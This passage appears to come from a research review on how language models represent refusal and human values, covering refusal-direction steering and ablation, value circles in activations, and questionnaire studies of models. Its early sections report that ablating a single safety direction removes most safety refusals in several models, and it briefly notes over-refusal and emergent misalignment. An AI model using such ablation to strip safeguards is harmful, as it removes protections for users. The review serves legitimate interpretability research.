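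In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions built from separate samples of the same kind had average similarities of about 0.97 or more, so noise doesn't explain the differences. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content and the other for the remaining four kinds.

The typical similarity of about 0.5 isn't evidence of a shared refusal component, because Joad and colleagues used the same pool of harmless prompts for ten of the eleven kinds. If the average activations for every kind and for the harmless prompts were all equally far apart, with nothing else in common, subtracting the harmless average from each kind would still give any two directions a similarity of exactly 0.5, the cosine of the 60° angle between two sides of an equilateral triangle.

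The eleven directions have an effective rank of about 2.4, calculated from the published similarities using the participation ratio. Subtracting their average, which removes the shared component whatever its source, raises the rank to about 4.3. Eleven unrelated kinds would give 10 after the same subtraction. The kinds are therefore related, but they don't reduce to one dimension or even to the two clusters.

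The table shows what happened when Joad and colleagues steered along each direction, and when they ablated a single direction derived from safety prompts.

| Requests used to build or test the direction | Main reason given when Gemma is steered along it | Refusals left after ablating the safety direction: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | Inability (100%) | 45% | 40% | 47% |
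| Have no determinate answer | Inability (92%) | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Need abilities the model lacks | Inability (100%) | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Leave out necessary information | Unclear request (76%) | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Raise safety concerns | Safety (56%) | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| General harmful requests | Safety (100%) | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Professional advice | Safety (100%) | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Over-refusal test | Safety (60%) | 4% | 30% | 6% |
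| Help with crimes | Safety (88%) | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | Safety (72%) | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Inappropriate topics | Safety (100%) | 0% | 4% | 0% |

### Whether a model refuses and how

Steering along any of the eleven directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. At the highest steering strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of each kind of request, whichever direction was used. This result alone is weak evidence that the directions have the same effect, because differences between them can't be seen when the model refuses almost everything.

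Results at lower strengths are more informative. At one intermediate setting, the seven safety and content directions made Gemma refuse 96 to 100% of harmless requests, while the other four made it refuse 47 to 71%. But the directions differed mainly in how much strength they needed to produce the same effect. The direction for crime made Gemma refuse 66% of harmless requests at half the strength that the direction for treating the model as a person needed, and at those strengths the two made it refuse nearly the same share of harmful requests (98% and 100%). The direction for missing information was an exception in the other two models. Even at the highest strength, it made Llama refuse only 65% of harmful requests and Qwen only 50%.

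The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. When someone asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for treating the model as a person produced the reply that an AI can't steal. The direction for professional advice produced a moral objection and a reminder that the model wasn't a lawyer. The effect was less consistent outside Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, for example, steering along the direction for treating the model as a person mostly produced refusals that cited safety.

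Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Removing the safety direction eliminated nearly all of Gemma's safety and content refusals, but left 34 to 45% of the others. Joad and colleagues chose test requests that Gemma had originally refused, so the figures for Llama and Qwen aren't before-and-after comparisons.

They also looked for a single direction that would work on every kind of refusal. The best one removed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama. In Gemma, it removed 97% of safety and content refusals but only 41% of other refusals. This supports the single-direction view for safety, and suggests that other refusals partly depend on something else.

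However, the choice of prompts had a large effect. Gemma's direction for general harmful requests removed only 1.8% of its refusals, while a direction built from a different selection of prompts in the same data set removed 76%. A direction that removes few refusals may therefore be a poor estimate of the right one, so its failure isn't good evidence of a separate mechanism.

### Shared features, topics and reasons

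Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared between the kinds. For each kind, they ranked features by how much more often each fired on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. Steering with the average of the top ten features raised refusal in much the same way as the original directions, while random features had a much weaker effect.

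Joad and colleagues then compared longer lists, of the top 1,000 features out of 16,384, at three layers of Gemma. At each layer, between 878 and 893 features were on all eleven lists. They describe these as a reusable core of refusal features, with a tail of features for particular styles and subjects. The core may be smaller than the overlap suggests, because few features are active at any one token, and lists this long may include many that barely differ between the two groups.

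The features also don't correspond neatly to reasons for refusing. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the prompts that activated it most, and the labels changed with the set of prompts used. It labelled one feature as being about harmful public messages when the prompts covered all the kinds of refusal, but about unsupported media when the prompts were requests beyond the model's abilities.

The subjects of the prompts can't explain the eleven directions on their own, although differences in the mix of subjects could still contribute. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts by subject without telling it their category. Every kind of refusal covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all eleven. The largest subject, violence and weapons, accounted for 12% of the prompts.

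In a second check, they kept each prompt's subject but rewrote it to invite a different kind of refusal, then built a new direction from the rewritten prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering Gemma along the new direction raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites meant to invite safety refusals instead raised the number citing safety from 26 to between 30 and 33, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The remaining two rewrites did not increase the kind of refusal they were meant to invite.

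Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The first rewrite supports this, but the others add little further support. Also, the comparison was with the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting changed the effect of the original directions.

### Do many reasons feed one decision?

These results suggest a compromise in which a model represents many reasons for refusing but combines them into one decision. In one sense this has to be true, because any choice between refusing and answering can be summarised by one number, the log-odds of refusal:

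L = log [P(refuse) / P(answer)]

For each request and layer, a small push raises L fastest in one direction. The compromise is informative only if that direction is roughly the same for every request.

Wang and colleagues found that one direction was sufficient to control refusals of harmful requests, and that different methods could produce distinct directions that worked comparably well. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) may explain why. It traced how refusal vectors from different sources affect a model, and found that they work through functionally similar pathways, which make up about 10% of the connections between the model's components. Control of these refusals therefore still counts as one dimension, because any one of these directions is enough.

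The compromise works less well for other refusals. Wang and colleagues found that directions taken from safety refusals did little to suppress refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything. Ablating directions built for those instructed refusals was ineffective in Llama and made Qwen's answers less coherent. But these directions came from completed refusals and completed helpful answers, so they may represent what a refusal looks like rather than what causes one.

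Mistaken refusals of harmless requests also seem to differ from refusals of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, whatever the task, while mistaken refusals varied with the task and occupied more dimensions. Similarly, Joad and colleagues found that a direction built from harmless requests the model had refused had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Their over-refusal direction in the table is much more similar to the safety directions, but they appear to have built it from the test's unsafe prompts.

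The compromise is therefore best supported when limited to harmful requests, where a model's judgment of harm and the wording of the request both influence a refusal that one direction can control. Even for these requests, Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions, which suggests that the difference in means doesn't capture the whole decision.

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across categories of risk, but that harmfulness directions could vary between categories. The paper suggests that narrow fine-tuning may cause emergent misalignment by acting on the shared refusal signal. This can't be the full explanation, because the version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became broadly misaligned. The variation in harmfulness directions matters for the comparison with human values because a model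 that distinguishes several kinds of harm may have several separate concerns, even if they all lead to refusal. Many of the other dimensions in this research instead concern a model's abilities, missing information or the wording of a request.

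## The view that models hold the structure of human values

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may also learn how human values fit together. If so, a single direction that controls refusal or misalignment is only the last step of a richer system that contains something like Schwartz's circle or the moral foundations. Researchers can check this by finding a direction for each value and comparing them. Compatible values should have similar directions, and conflicting values should have opposite ones.

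### The circle in a model's activations

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, made this comparison for Schwartz's nineteen values and a twentieth, objectivity, which they placed between tolerance and freedom of thought. They assembled 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses one value, and an answer neutral about that value. Most of the answers that express a value come from a collection of 9,324 arguments about politics, religion and other public issues, which crowdworkers had labelled with the values they saw in them. Language models wrote the matching neutral answers, and 89 of the 100 checked by hand were valid.

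Using 200 examples per value, they found a direction for each value and subtracted the average of all 20 to remove the common component. They then compared the cosine similarity of each pair with the similarity that the circle predicts:

predicted similarity = cos(18° × k)

Here k is the number of steps between the two values, going the shorter way round the circle. The similarity should be 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposites.

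The highest rank correlation across the 190 pairs was 0.51, where 1 would mean that the measured similarities put every pair in the predicted order. It came from directions built from sparse autoencoder features in the base version of a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. Directions computed as ordinary differences in means gave 0.46 in the same model and 0.50 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. These figures changed little with new examples or paraphrases of the old ones, so particular wordings don't explain them.

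The crowdworkers' labels may explain part of the match. The 9,324 arguments produced about 25,500 examples, so the average argument counts as an example of nearly three values. If people tend to see personal and societal security in the same arguments, the directions for those two values will be similar partly because they come from similar texts. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample where about half the examples had only one label. The correlation for differences in means fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 in Qwen, and they attribute the drop partly to the different mix of examples. But shared labels would also raise the correlation for unsteered activations, so they could still explain part of the drop.

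### What the correlation says about dimensions

Even a perfect correlation with the circle wouldn't show whether a model's 20 value directions occupy two dimensions or twenty. The predicted similarities describe a flat figure, so directions that matched them exactly would have an effective rank of 2. If each direction also had an equally large part of its own, unrelated to the others, the directions would occupy more dimensions, but every similarity would shrink by the same factor and the correlation would stay the same.

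The study's best rank correlation with the circle doesn't even rule out a single dimension. If the 20 directions formed two opposed groups, one for each half of the circle, with every direction in a group identical, they would all lie along a single line. Their rank correlation with the circle would still be 0.55, slightly higher than the study's best result.

A more informative measure in the study is how much more similar values are within a family than across opposing groups. When directions were computed as differences in means, the average gap was about 0.39. If the directions lay exactly on a circle or a line, the gap would be well over 1, so most of each direction must lie outside the plane of the circle. Some of that part is noise, and some is probably subject matter, since arguments about protecting nature mention rivers and forests whatever values they express. The rest could be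 real differences between neighbouring values, like the variation in people's values that the circle doesn't capture.

Han and colleagues found a flatter arrangement of Schwartz's ten basic values. For each value, they isolated what its direction in spontaneous answers had in common with its direction in answers to value prompts. Two principal components accounted for 72.5% of the variation among these ten shared directions and placed them in a rough circle. The 72.5% figure means the effective rank can't be higher than about 3.7.

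### Directions that steer without forming a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven ways of finding directions. Four use the activations that value-laden and neutral answers produce, usually by averaging them. The other three start from behaviour and adjust a vector until the model chooses the value-laden answer. The table shows how well each method's directions matched the circle, and by how many percentage points each method raised the share of questions on which the model chose the value-laden answer.

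| Method | Match with circle: Qwen base | Qwen instruction-tuned | Llama base | Steering gain: Qwen base | Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |
| *Based on activations* | | | | | |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Rotation towards the difference in means | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
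| Path set by a trained classifier | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| *Based on behaviour* | | | | | |
| Training on preferred answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Training on answer probabilities | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Simulated training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

In Qwen, two of the three behaviour-based methods steered about as well as most of the others, but their directions showed almost no trace of the circle. This is probably because many different vectors can push a model towards a given answer. Training stops at any vector that works, even if it doesn't resemble the model's own representation of the value. Similarly, extra income alone could win the lender's approval without showing how the lender weighs the five criteria.

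The methods differed more in Llama, where the three built on averages added 18 to 20 points and the behaviour-based ones added only 6 to 8. Vectors with so little effect may also be poor estimates, which could explain why the circle is missing in Llama. The Qwen results are better evidence that a vector can control a value-related choice without capturing how that value relates to others.

This makes a low control count weaker evidence that a model's values are simple. In Qwen, the two kinds of direction steer about equally well, but only one kind preserves the relationships between values, and steering success alone doesn't reveal that difference.

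### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models matched the circle better. With differences in means, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 models grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 12 billion. Size wasn't the only influence, since Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters reached 0.38, while a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion reached 0.41. The set-up also affected the scores. With differences in means, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.37 in this comparison of model families but 0.50 in the comparison of methods.

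Instruction tuning instead lowered the correlation, from 0.46 to 0.24 for differences in means and from 0.51 to 0.33 for sparse autoencoder features. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that training a model as an assistant may conflict with keeping a rich internal representation of values. However, they compared versions with and without instruction tuning for only one model, Qwen3.5 9B.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Its results suggest that the effect depends on the model family. Instruction tuning made all five moral foundations harder to distinguish from non-moral text in Qwen2.5 7B, but it made care much easier to distinguish in Llama 3.1 8B and purity easier in Mistral 7B. The weaker circle in Qwen3.5 may therefore come from how its developers train their models, not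 from instruction tuning in general.

### Steering one value and measuring the others

If a model's values are connected as people's are, steering towards one value should also strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of the 20 values and measured how often the model then chose the value-laden answer to questions about each of the other 19. Some steering directions strongly affect all the values, and some values are easy to strengthen, so the researchers subtracted the average effect of each direction and the average effect on each value.

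They then grouped the results by distance around the circle, from one step to ten. With the activation-based methods, the remaining effect tended to fall as distance increased. The rank correlation between closeness and effect was 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. With the behaviour-based methods, it was 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and negative in Llama.

Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as strengthening compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. The result doesn't establish suppression, because they subtracted the averages first. If steering towards achievement raised the score for power by 12 points and the score for tolerance by 4, and the average rise was 8, tolerance would come out at −4 even though it had risen. The result shows only that opposing values gained less than neighbouring ones.

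The test also never makes the model choose between opposing values such as security and stimulation. Each question offers one value-laden answer and one neutral answer, so a model could pick the security answer on one question and the stimulation answer on the next without conflict. If the example texts for neighbouring values overlap in content, a direction for one value would also help with questions about the other, whether or not the model weighs the two values together.

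### Moral foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues looked for the five original moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). They used GPT-5 mini to expand a standard set of one-sentence scenes to about 200 per foundation. In one care scene, a teenager laughs at a stranger fumbling with their groceries. Another 200 or so scenes show people breaking social conventions without doing anything morally wrong. The researchers computed each foundation's direction as the difference in means between its scenes and the convention-breaking scenes.

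The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that were not used to build the directions. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation tended to lie further along its direction than non-moral posts did, but the separation was modest. In the median base model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random comparison post about 61% of the time. For loyalty the figure was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported the layer with the clearest separation for each model and foundation.

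They then used sparse autoencoders to look for narrower concepts within each foundation. In Llama 3.1 8B, separate features close to the care direction responded to physical suffering and to emotional distress. Features close to the authority direction included one for government rules and one for job hierarchies. GPT-5.1 named the features based on the texts that activated them most strongly, and human reviewers corrected about 8% of its interpretations.

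Some of the features have little to do with morality. One that GPT-5.1 assigned to authority responds to polite, expert-sounding advice, such as tips on dealing with clutter, and another responds to job titles containing the word "assistant". A feature assigned to fairness responds to discussions of how strong a study's evidence is. The foundation directions therefore seem to include topics and styles of writing that merely accompany moral subjects. No feature received a confident label for loyalty.

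Steering had a more consistent effect. Yu and colleagues added each direction to the models' activations, at up to 20% of their normal size, then gave the models a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked. The questionnaire scores often changed only slightly. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a typical slope was 1.42, so the strongest steering moved the score by about 0.3 on a five-point scale.

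### Several moral dimensions or one of harm

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models separate morality into several dimensions that can't be reduced to one another. They take this as support for moral foundations theory over Kurt Gray's account, in which moral judgment depends on perceived harm.

Much of this evidence compares each foundation with non-moral text, so it can't show whether a model represents the five foundations separately or represents only how morally charged a text is. In the second case, posts about care, loyalty and purity would all score higher on that one dimension than non-moral posts, and all five foundations would pass the test. The steering results have a similar problem because they cover only the foundation each direction was meant to change. A direction that raised all five scores equally would look just as successful.

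The comparisons between foundations are a better test, and they give a count below five. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in every model, base or instruction-tuned, with a gap of 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations between their posts. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.07 for loyalty and authority and 0.82 for purity and authority. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random pair of posts, one from each foundation, would be in the right order 52% of the time at a gap of 0.07 and 72% of the time at 0.82.

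Purity was separate from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In 12 models, fairness was also closer to authority than to care, although the theory usually groups fairness with care. The five foundations therefore formed about three groups: care, purity, and a combination of fairness, loyalty and authority. Yu and colleagues attribute this to pretraining and assistant training that together reward compliance. Loyalty and authority were also nearly merged in the base models, so assistant training can't be the whole explanation.

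Abootorabi and colleagues used the six-foundation theory and found a weak version of the usual grouping. They grouped equality with care, and proportionality with loyalty, authority and purity. Using differences in means, they found that similarities were about 0.10 higher between foundations in the same group than between foundations in different groups. The two studies may be compatible if the fairness scenes that Yu's group used mostly show cheating, which violates proportionality more than equality.

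Because there are three groups rather than one, the results count against the idea that a model represents nothing about morality except an amount of harm. But they don't refute Gray's account, because a model could recognise disloyalty and impurity as different subjects and still rate both by the harm they seem to cause. To test this, researchers would need scenes in which harm and the foundations vary independently, to check whether the foundations still affect judgments of wrongness when harm stays the same. Yu and colleagues say they don't know how their directions relate to Gray's theory.

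Separable directions may only show that a model has learned how people use moral words. Posts about purity and loyalty use different vocabulary, and a model has to distinguish them to predict text. It would also have separable directions for football and cooking, which are topics rather than values. This matters for moral judgments because the models Liga and colleagues tested could identify the standard that applied to a case, but that information barely influenced their verdicts.

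Yu and colleagues also tested the link between the two theories of values by steering the models from authority towards care and then giving them Schwartz's 21-question survey. Under the two theories, universalism and benevolence should rise, and tradition and conformity should fall. Across six such outcomes and 14 models, 76% of the changes were in the predicted direction, compared with 50% by chance. The six outcomes overlap, however, and the results varied widely. All six changed as predicted in eight models, and none did in one model. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models. These results suggest that many models connect moral foundations with Schwartz's values, although a single axis from care to authority would be enough to produce them.

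### A circle from the wording of a questionnaire

*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* found much of the circle without collecting answers from people or models. The researchers ran each of the 57 questions in the revised version of Schwartz's questionnaire through a sentence-embedding model. The model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers subtracted the average embedding of all 57 questions, then analysed the numbers as if each position in the list were a respondent.

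This gave a correlation for each of the 171 pairs of values. The correlations from the best of five embedding models had a correlation of 0.74 with those from people in 49 cultural groups, which accounts for 55% of the variation. Multidimensional scaling arranged the values in a rough circle. The researchers rotated this map to fit the human one and found agreement of 0.88 on the first dimension and 0.82 on the second, which they describe as fair by the usual conventions. One difference was that stimulation was closer to hedonism than it is in people's answers.

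Embeddings of the questionnaire's wording also reproduced one of its weaknesses. Humility was the least reliable of the nineteen values both in the embeddings (0.46) and in people's answers (0.47), perhaps because its questions differ too much in meaning.

Part of the structure comes from the questionnaire itself. Its three questions for each value were written to express the same idea, so they naturally get similar embeddings. This doesn't explain why neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are also similar. The most likely reason is that people write about them in similar contexts, and embedding models learn from those contexts. The models may also have memorised the structure during training, from the questionnaire, which is available online, or from articles about the theory. The researchers doubt that this matters much, since they gave the models no hint that they were looking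 for values.

A model's activations can therefore contain much of the circle just because the model represents what sentences mean. This could plausibly also explain the results of Abootorabi's group, whose directions came from written arguments about values. The two correlations, 0.74 and 0.51, aren't directly comparable, because one measures agreement with human answers and the other agreement with an idealised circle.

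### How far wording explains people's answers

If wording alone produces much of the circle, it may also produce part of the human circle. The *semantic theory of survey response* holds that people's answers to two questions correlate largely because the questions mean similar things. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) review the evidence for it in *semanticfa*. In the workplace surveys that first supported the theory, similarity of meaning accounted for 47 to 79% of the variation in the correlations between questions. The same methods predicted almost none of this variation in a personality questionnaire, although newer embedding models have done better.

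Yanitski and Westbury compared embeddings of a 50-question personality test with answers from 874,434 people. Questions with more similar meanings tended to get more similar answers, with a correlation of 0.46. Agreement between the two sets of factors was 0.92 for openness but only 0.52 for agreeableness, because some agreeableness questions were worded like extraversion questions.

People's answers also contain patterns that the wording lacks. In a Japanese study, insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the embeddings. The two probably occur together because of how bodies work. Embeddings also handle opposites badly. In one widely used model, the embedding of a statement about being the life of the party was roughly as close to that of a statement about staying in the background, which means the opposite, as to that of one about making friends easily.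 The circle depends on opposites, so this may be one reason embeddings reproduce it imperfectly.

Language models sometimes use more than similarity of meaning to predict people's survey answers. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) gave three models some of each person's answers and asked the models to fill in the rest. They compared the results with a simple method that picks whichever answer is closest in meaning to one the person has already given. All three models beat this method on a survey about self-driving cars, but on a less familiar survey about light electric vehicles, they did no better than it when they had only 20% of a person's answers.

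### Knowing a value and holding it

A model knows a value if it can recognise what the value favours and predict what someone who cares about it would say or do. It holds the value if the value shapes the model's own choices across many situations, even when nobody has mentioned it. A historian can know the values of a medieval monastery in detail without living by them.

In the simple model of the circle, a person rates value k at a cos θₖ + b sin θₖ. Knowing how values are related means knowing the angles θₖ. Holding values also requires priorities, a and b, which the embeddings of a questionnaire don't supply. For example, the embeddings show that freedom and obedience conflict, but not which one has priority.

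The results from base models suggest that the circle mainly reflects knowledge of human values. A base model learns to continue text by monks, stockbrokers and activists alike, so it has to represent their different values but does not need to prefer one set. The circle was clearest in the base version of Qwen3.5 and faded when training turned that model into an assistant with more consistent preferences. The match also improved with model size, as one would expect of knowledge about language.

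Steering shows that a direction can change a model's answers, but not that it influenced them before the intervention. Ablation would test this better. If removing the security direction made an otherwise unmodified model give more reckless financial advice, that would be evidence that the direction had been influencing its advice. Neither Abootorabi's group nor Yu's reports such an experiment.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured models' knowledge of values separately from their choices. They turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, study, relationships and ethics into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that reflect different values from Schwartz's list of ten. When they named a value and asked four models which action fitted it best, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. Two human experts averaged 91.3% on a sample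 of 50 questions, so the models knew the ten values nearly as well as the experts.

They also asked ten models and 47 people to choose an action without naming a value, and compared the choices with answers to Schwartz's 40-question survey. The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. A correlation across only ten values is imprecise, so the difference between models and people means little. If the weak correlation is evidence that models don't hold the values they state, it is nearly as strong evidence that people don't either.

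The choices may also be weaker evidence about values than they seem. All ten models favoured almost the same values, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 between every pair, and their average choices correlated at 0.99 with people's average choices. But GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote the possible actions, and an action written to express power may often just look like bad advice. If so, models and people could agree because they recognise sensible advice, even if they rank the ten values differently.

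The gap between stated values and choices varies by value. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared GPT-4o mini's statements about 56 values with the actions it chose, using prompts set in twelve countries. The two were close for most values but differed noticeably for a few, including independence and choosing one's own goals. A model may therefore act on some of its stated values and not on others.

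## The view that models' answers have a structure of their own

Psychologists found the dimensions of human values by studying how people differ. A language model could describe Schwartz's circle accurately and still differ from other models in ways the circle doesn't cover, such as how readily it describes itself as having feelings. Several groups have therefore treated models as survey respondents and looked for dimensions in their answers. Some conclude that these dimensions differ from the human ones.

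*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places models and World Values Survey respondents in a space with one axis for each of Schwartz's ten values, and concludes that models' values differ from people's. Because the space has only those ten axes, this method can't reveal an eleventh dimension. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* argues that values in models remain connected differently from values in people, despite training meant to align them. The connections could differ even if models' and people's values had the same number of dimensions.

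### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues searched much more broadly, giving 50 models 45 questionnaires written for people. Eleven covered values and attitudes, including a Schwartz survey and a moral foundations questionnaire. The rest covered personality, emotions, mental health, thinking styles, relationships and well-being. Each request contained one question with its answer scale, and the model had to reply with a single number. The prompt didn't say whether to answer as a person or as an AI.

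The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, using the first factor or principal component of its answers, because analysing all 1,354 usable questions together would have given long questionnaires more weight. They then ran a principal component analysis on the table of 50 models and 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variation, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. The largest component in a random table of this size would account for about 8%, so the first two are clearly larger than chance would produce, but the third may not be.

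These figures give a participation ratio of about 4 out of a possible 45. Most of the reduction comes from the first component. Without it, the ratio would be between 8 and 12, though some of the remaining variation is noise.

The first component isn't specific to one kind of questionnaire. Models' scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with it above 0.5 in absolute value. It also separates models from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5, while the full set of 50 models ranged from −10.3 to 8.1.

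Within single questionnaires, parallel analysis kept three factors for the Schwartz survey and two for the moral foundations questionnaire, in both cases fewer than the theory lists. But only 35 models answered every question in the first and 34 in the second. With samples this small, a factor has to account for roughly a tenth of the variation before parallel analysis can distinguish it from chance, so the true numbers could be higher.

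### What the largest component measures

Plisiecki and colleagues call the first component the Pinocchio dimension. They think it partly reflects how readily a model describes itself as having inner experience, and they tested this in three ways.

They began with the wording of the questions. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' answers and models' positions on the component. The correlation tended to be higher for questions close in meaning to words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as "dizziness" and "grief", and lower for questions closer to words about organisations and hospitality. But wording accounted for only about 7% of the differences in correlation between questions.

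Next, they asked the same models to answer as a typical human would. The typical variation between models on a question fell by about 61%. Some of the largest falls were on questions about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, as one would expect if the models had disagreed about whether to claim such experiences. But others were on unrelated traits such as persistence. A score that gave the most weight to the questions with the largest falls had a correlation of 0.86 with the first component. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores come from the same answers, and a component this large would correlate with many averages of them.

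Finally, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 questions on six properties:

- how far the question concerns inner life
- how far it concerns observable behaviour
- how far it concerns beliefs about other people or the world
- how much it depends on specifically human circumstances
- how pleasant the thing it describes is
- how good agreeing would make the respondent look

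When the researchers analysed all six ratings together, two had a clear effect. Questions about inner life had higher correlations with the component (standardised coefficient 0.23), and questions with flattering content had lower ones (−0.41). Models that score high on the component are therefore more willing to claim feelings, including unflattering ones, while models that score low tend to deny such feelings and describe themselves favourably.

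The six properties together explain 22.1% of the variation in how strongly questions relate to the component. Part of the rest is noise, since models gave the same answer only 70.5% of the time when a question appeared twice in the same questionnaire. Social desirability had a larger effect than willingness to claim experience, which therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The numbering of the answers may account for some of the rest. Seven of the ten questions with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire whose standard form uses 1 for "very true" and 4 for "very false". If the researchers kept that numbering, a negative correlation means models at the upper end agreed with statements such as "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit". The pattern would then fit the inner-experience reading better than it appears to from the published correlations.

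No people took part in the study, so it can't show directly that humans lack this dimension. People differ in how favourably they describe themselves, but hardly anyone would deny having feelings. A dimension for claiming inner experience could therefore easily appear among models and not among people.

This is good evidence that human questionnaires measure something different when models answer them. It is much weaker evidence that models have few values, because claiming to have feelings isn't a value. The Pinocchio dimension is more like the common component in people's value ratings.

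Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the component comes from training models to be agreeable without presenting themselves as human. They note that the large differences between models from the same company make a deliberate policy less likely.

### Values in the models' own words

Questionnaires written for people can miss values specific to models. In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) therefore prompted models to name their own values, using 15 differently worded requests for words describing those values. To get enough respondents, they ran more than 30 models with several sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. They counted each combination of model and settings as one respondent, which gave them 525.

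The respondents produced 43,884 words, 197 of them different. Biedma and colleagues used factor analysis to find words that tended to appear together, then grouped the words by meaning. They ended up with three dimensions:

- competence, with words such as "accuracy" and "efficiency"
- character, with words such as "empathy" and "kindness"
- integrity, with words such as "fairness" and "transparency"

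The researchers report that these dimensions don't conflict, unlike opposite values on Schwartz's circle.

However, the method was unlikely to find a conflict. Values conflict only when a respondent has to give up some of one to get more of another, and a model can add a good quality to a list without giving up any others. Eight of the 15 prompts also stated that the model was a language model, which probably made words like "accuracy" and "helpful" more likely.

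By contrast, base models' answers contained 564 different words, including "religion", "family" and "money", which formed four dimensions similar to Schwartz's four groups. Biedma and colleagues conclude that models acquire human values in pretraining and that later training changes them. But, like the circle in base models' activations, the four dimensions are better evidence that the models have learned about human values than that they have those values.

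In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected text that models had written and used another model to identify the values behind it. They did not ask models directly about their values, because people often give acceptable answers to such questions instead of accurate ones. After removing duplicates and near-duplicates, they had 123 values. They then wrote a request for advice to test each value, and used a trained evaluator to judge which values each reply supported or opposed.

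Their 693 respondents were 33 instruction-tuned models, each paired with 21 different instructions. One instruction told the model to be a helpful assistant, nineteen each told it to desire a different one of Schwartz's nineteen values, and the last told it to care about animal welfare. A principal component analysis of their scores gave the five factors in the table, which also shows the Schwartz value most strongly correlated with each.

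| Factor | Values that contribute most | Closest Schwartz value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence | 0.645 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security | −0.779 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security | 0.624 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement | 0.655 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | Universalism | 0.465 |

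Ye and colleagues also found a circular pattern. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking, which was opposite rule-following on the circle. That contrast is close to Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. Only one of the five factors, rationality, looks much different from anything in Schwartz's theory, so the results are fairly weak evidence that models' answers have a structure of their own.

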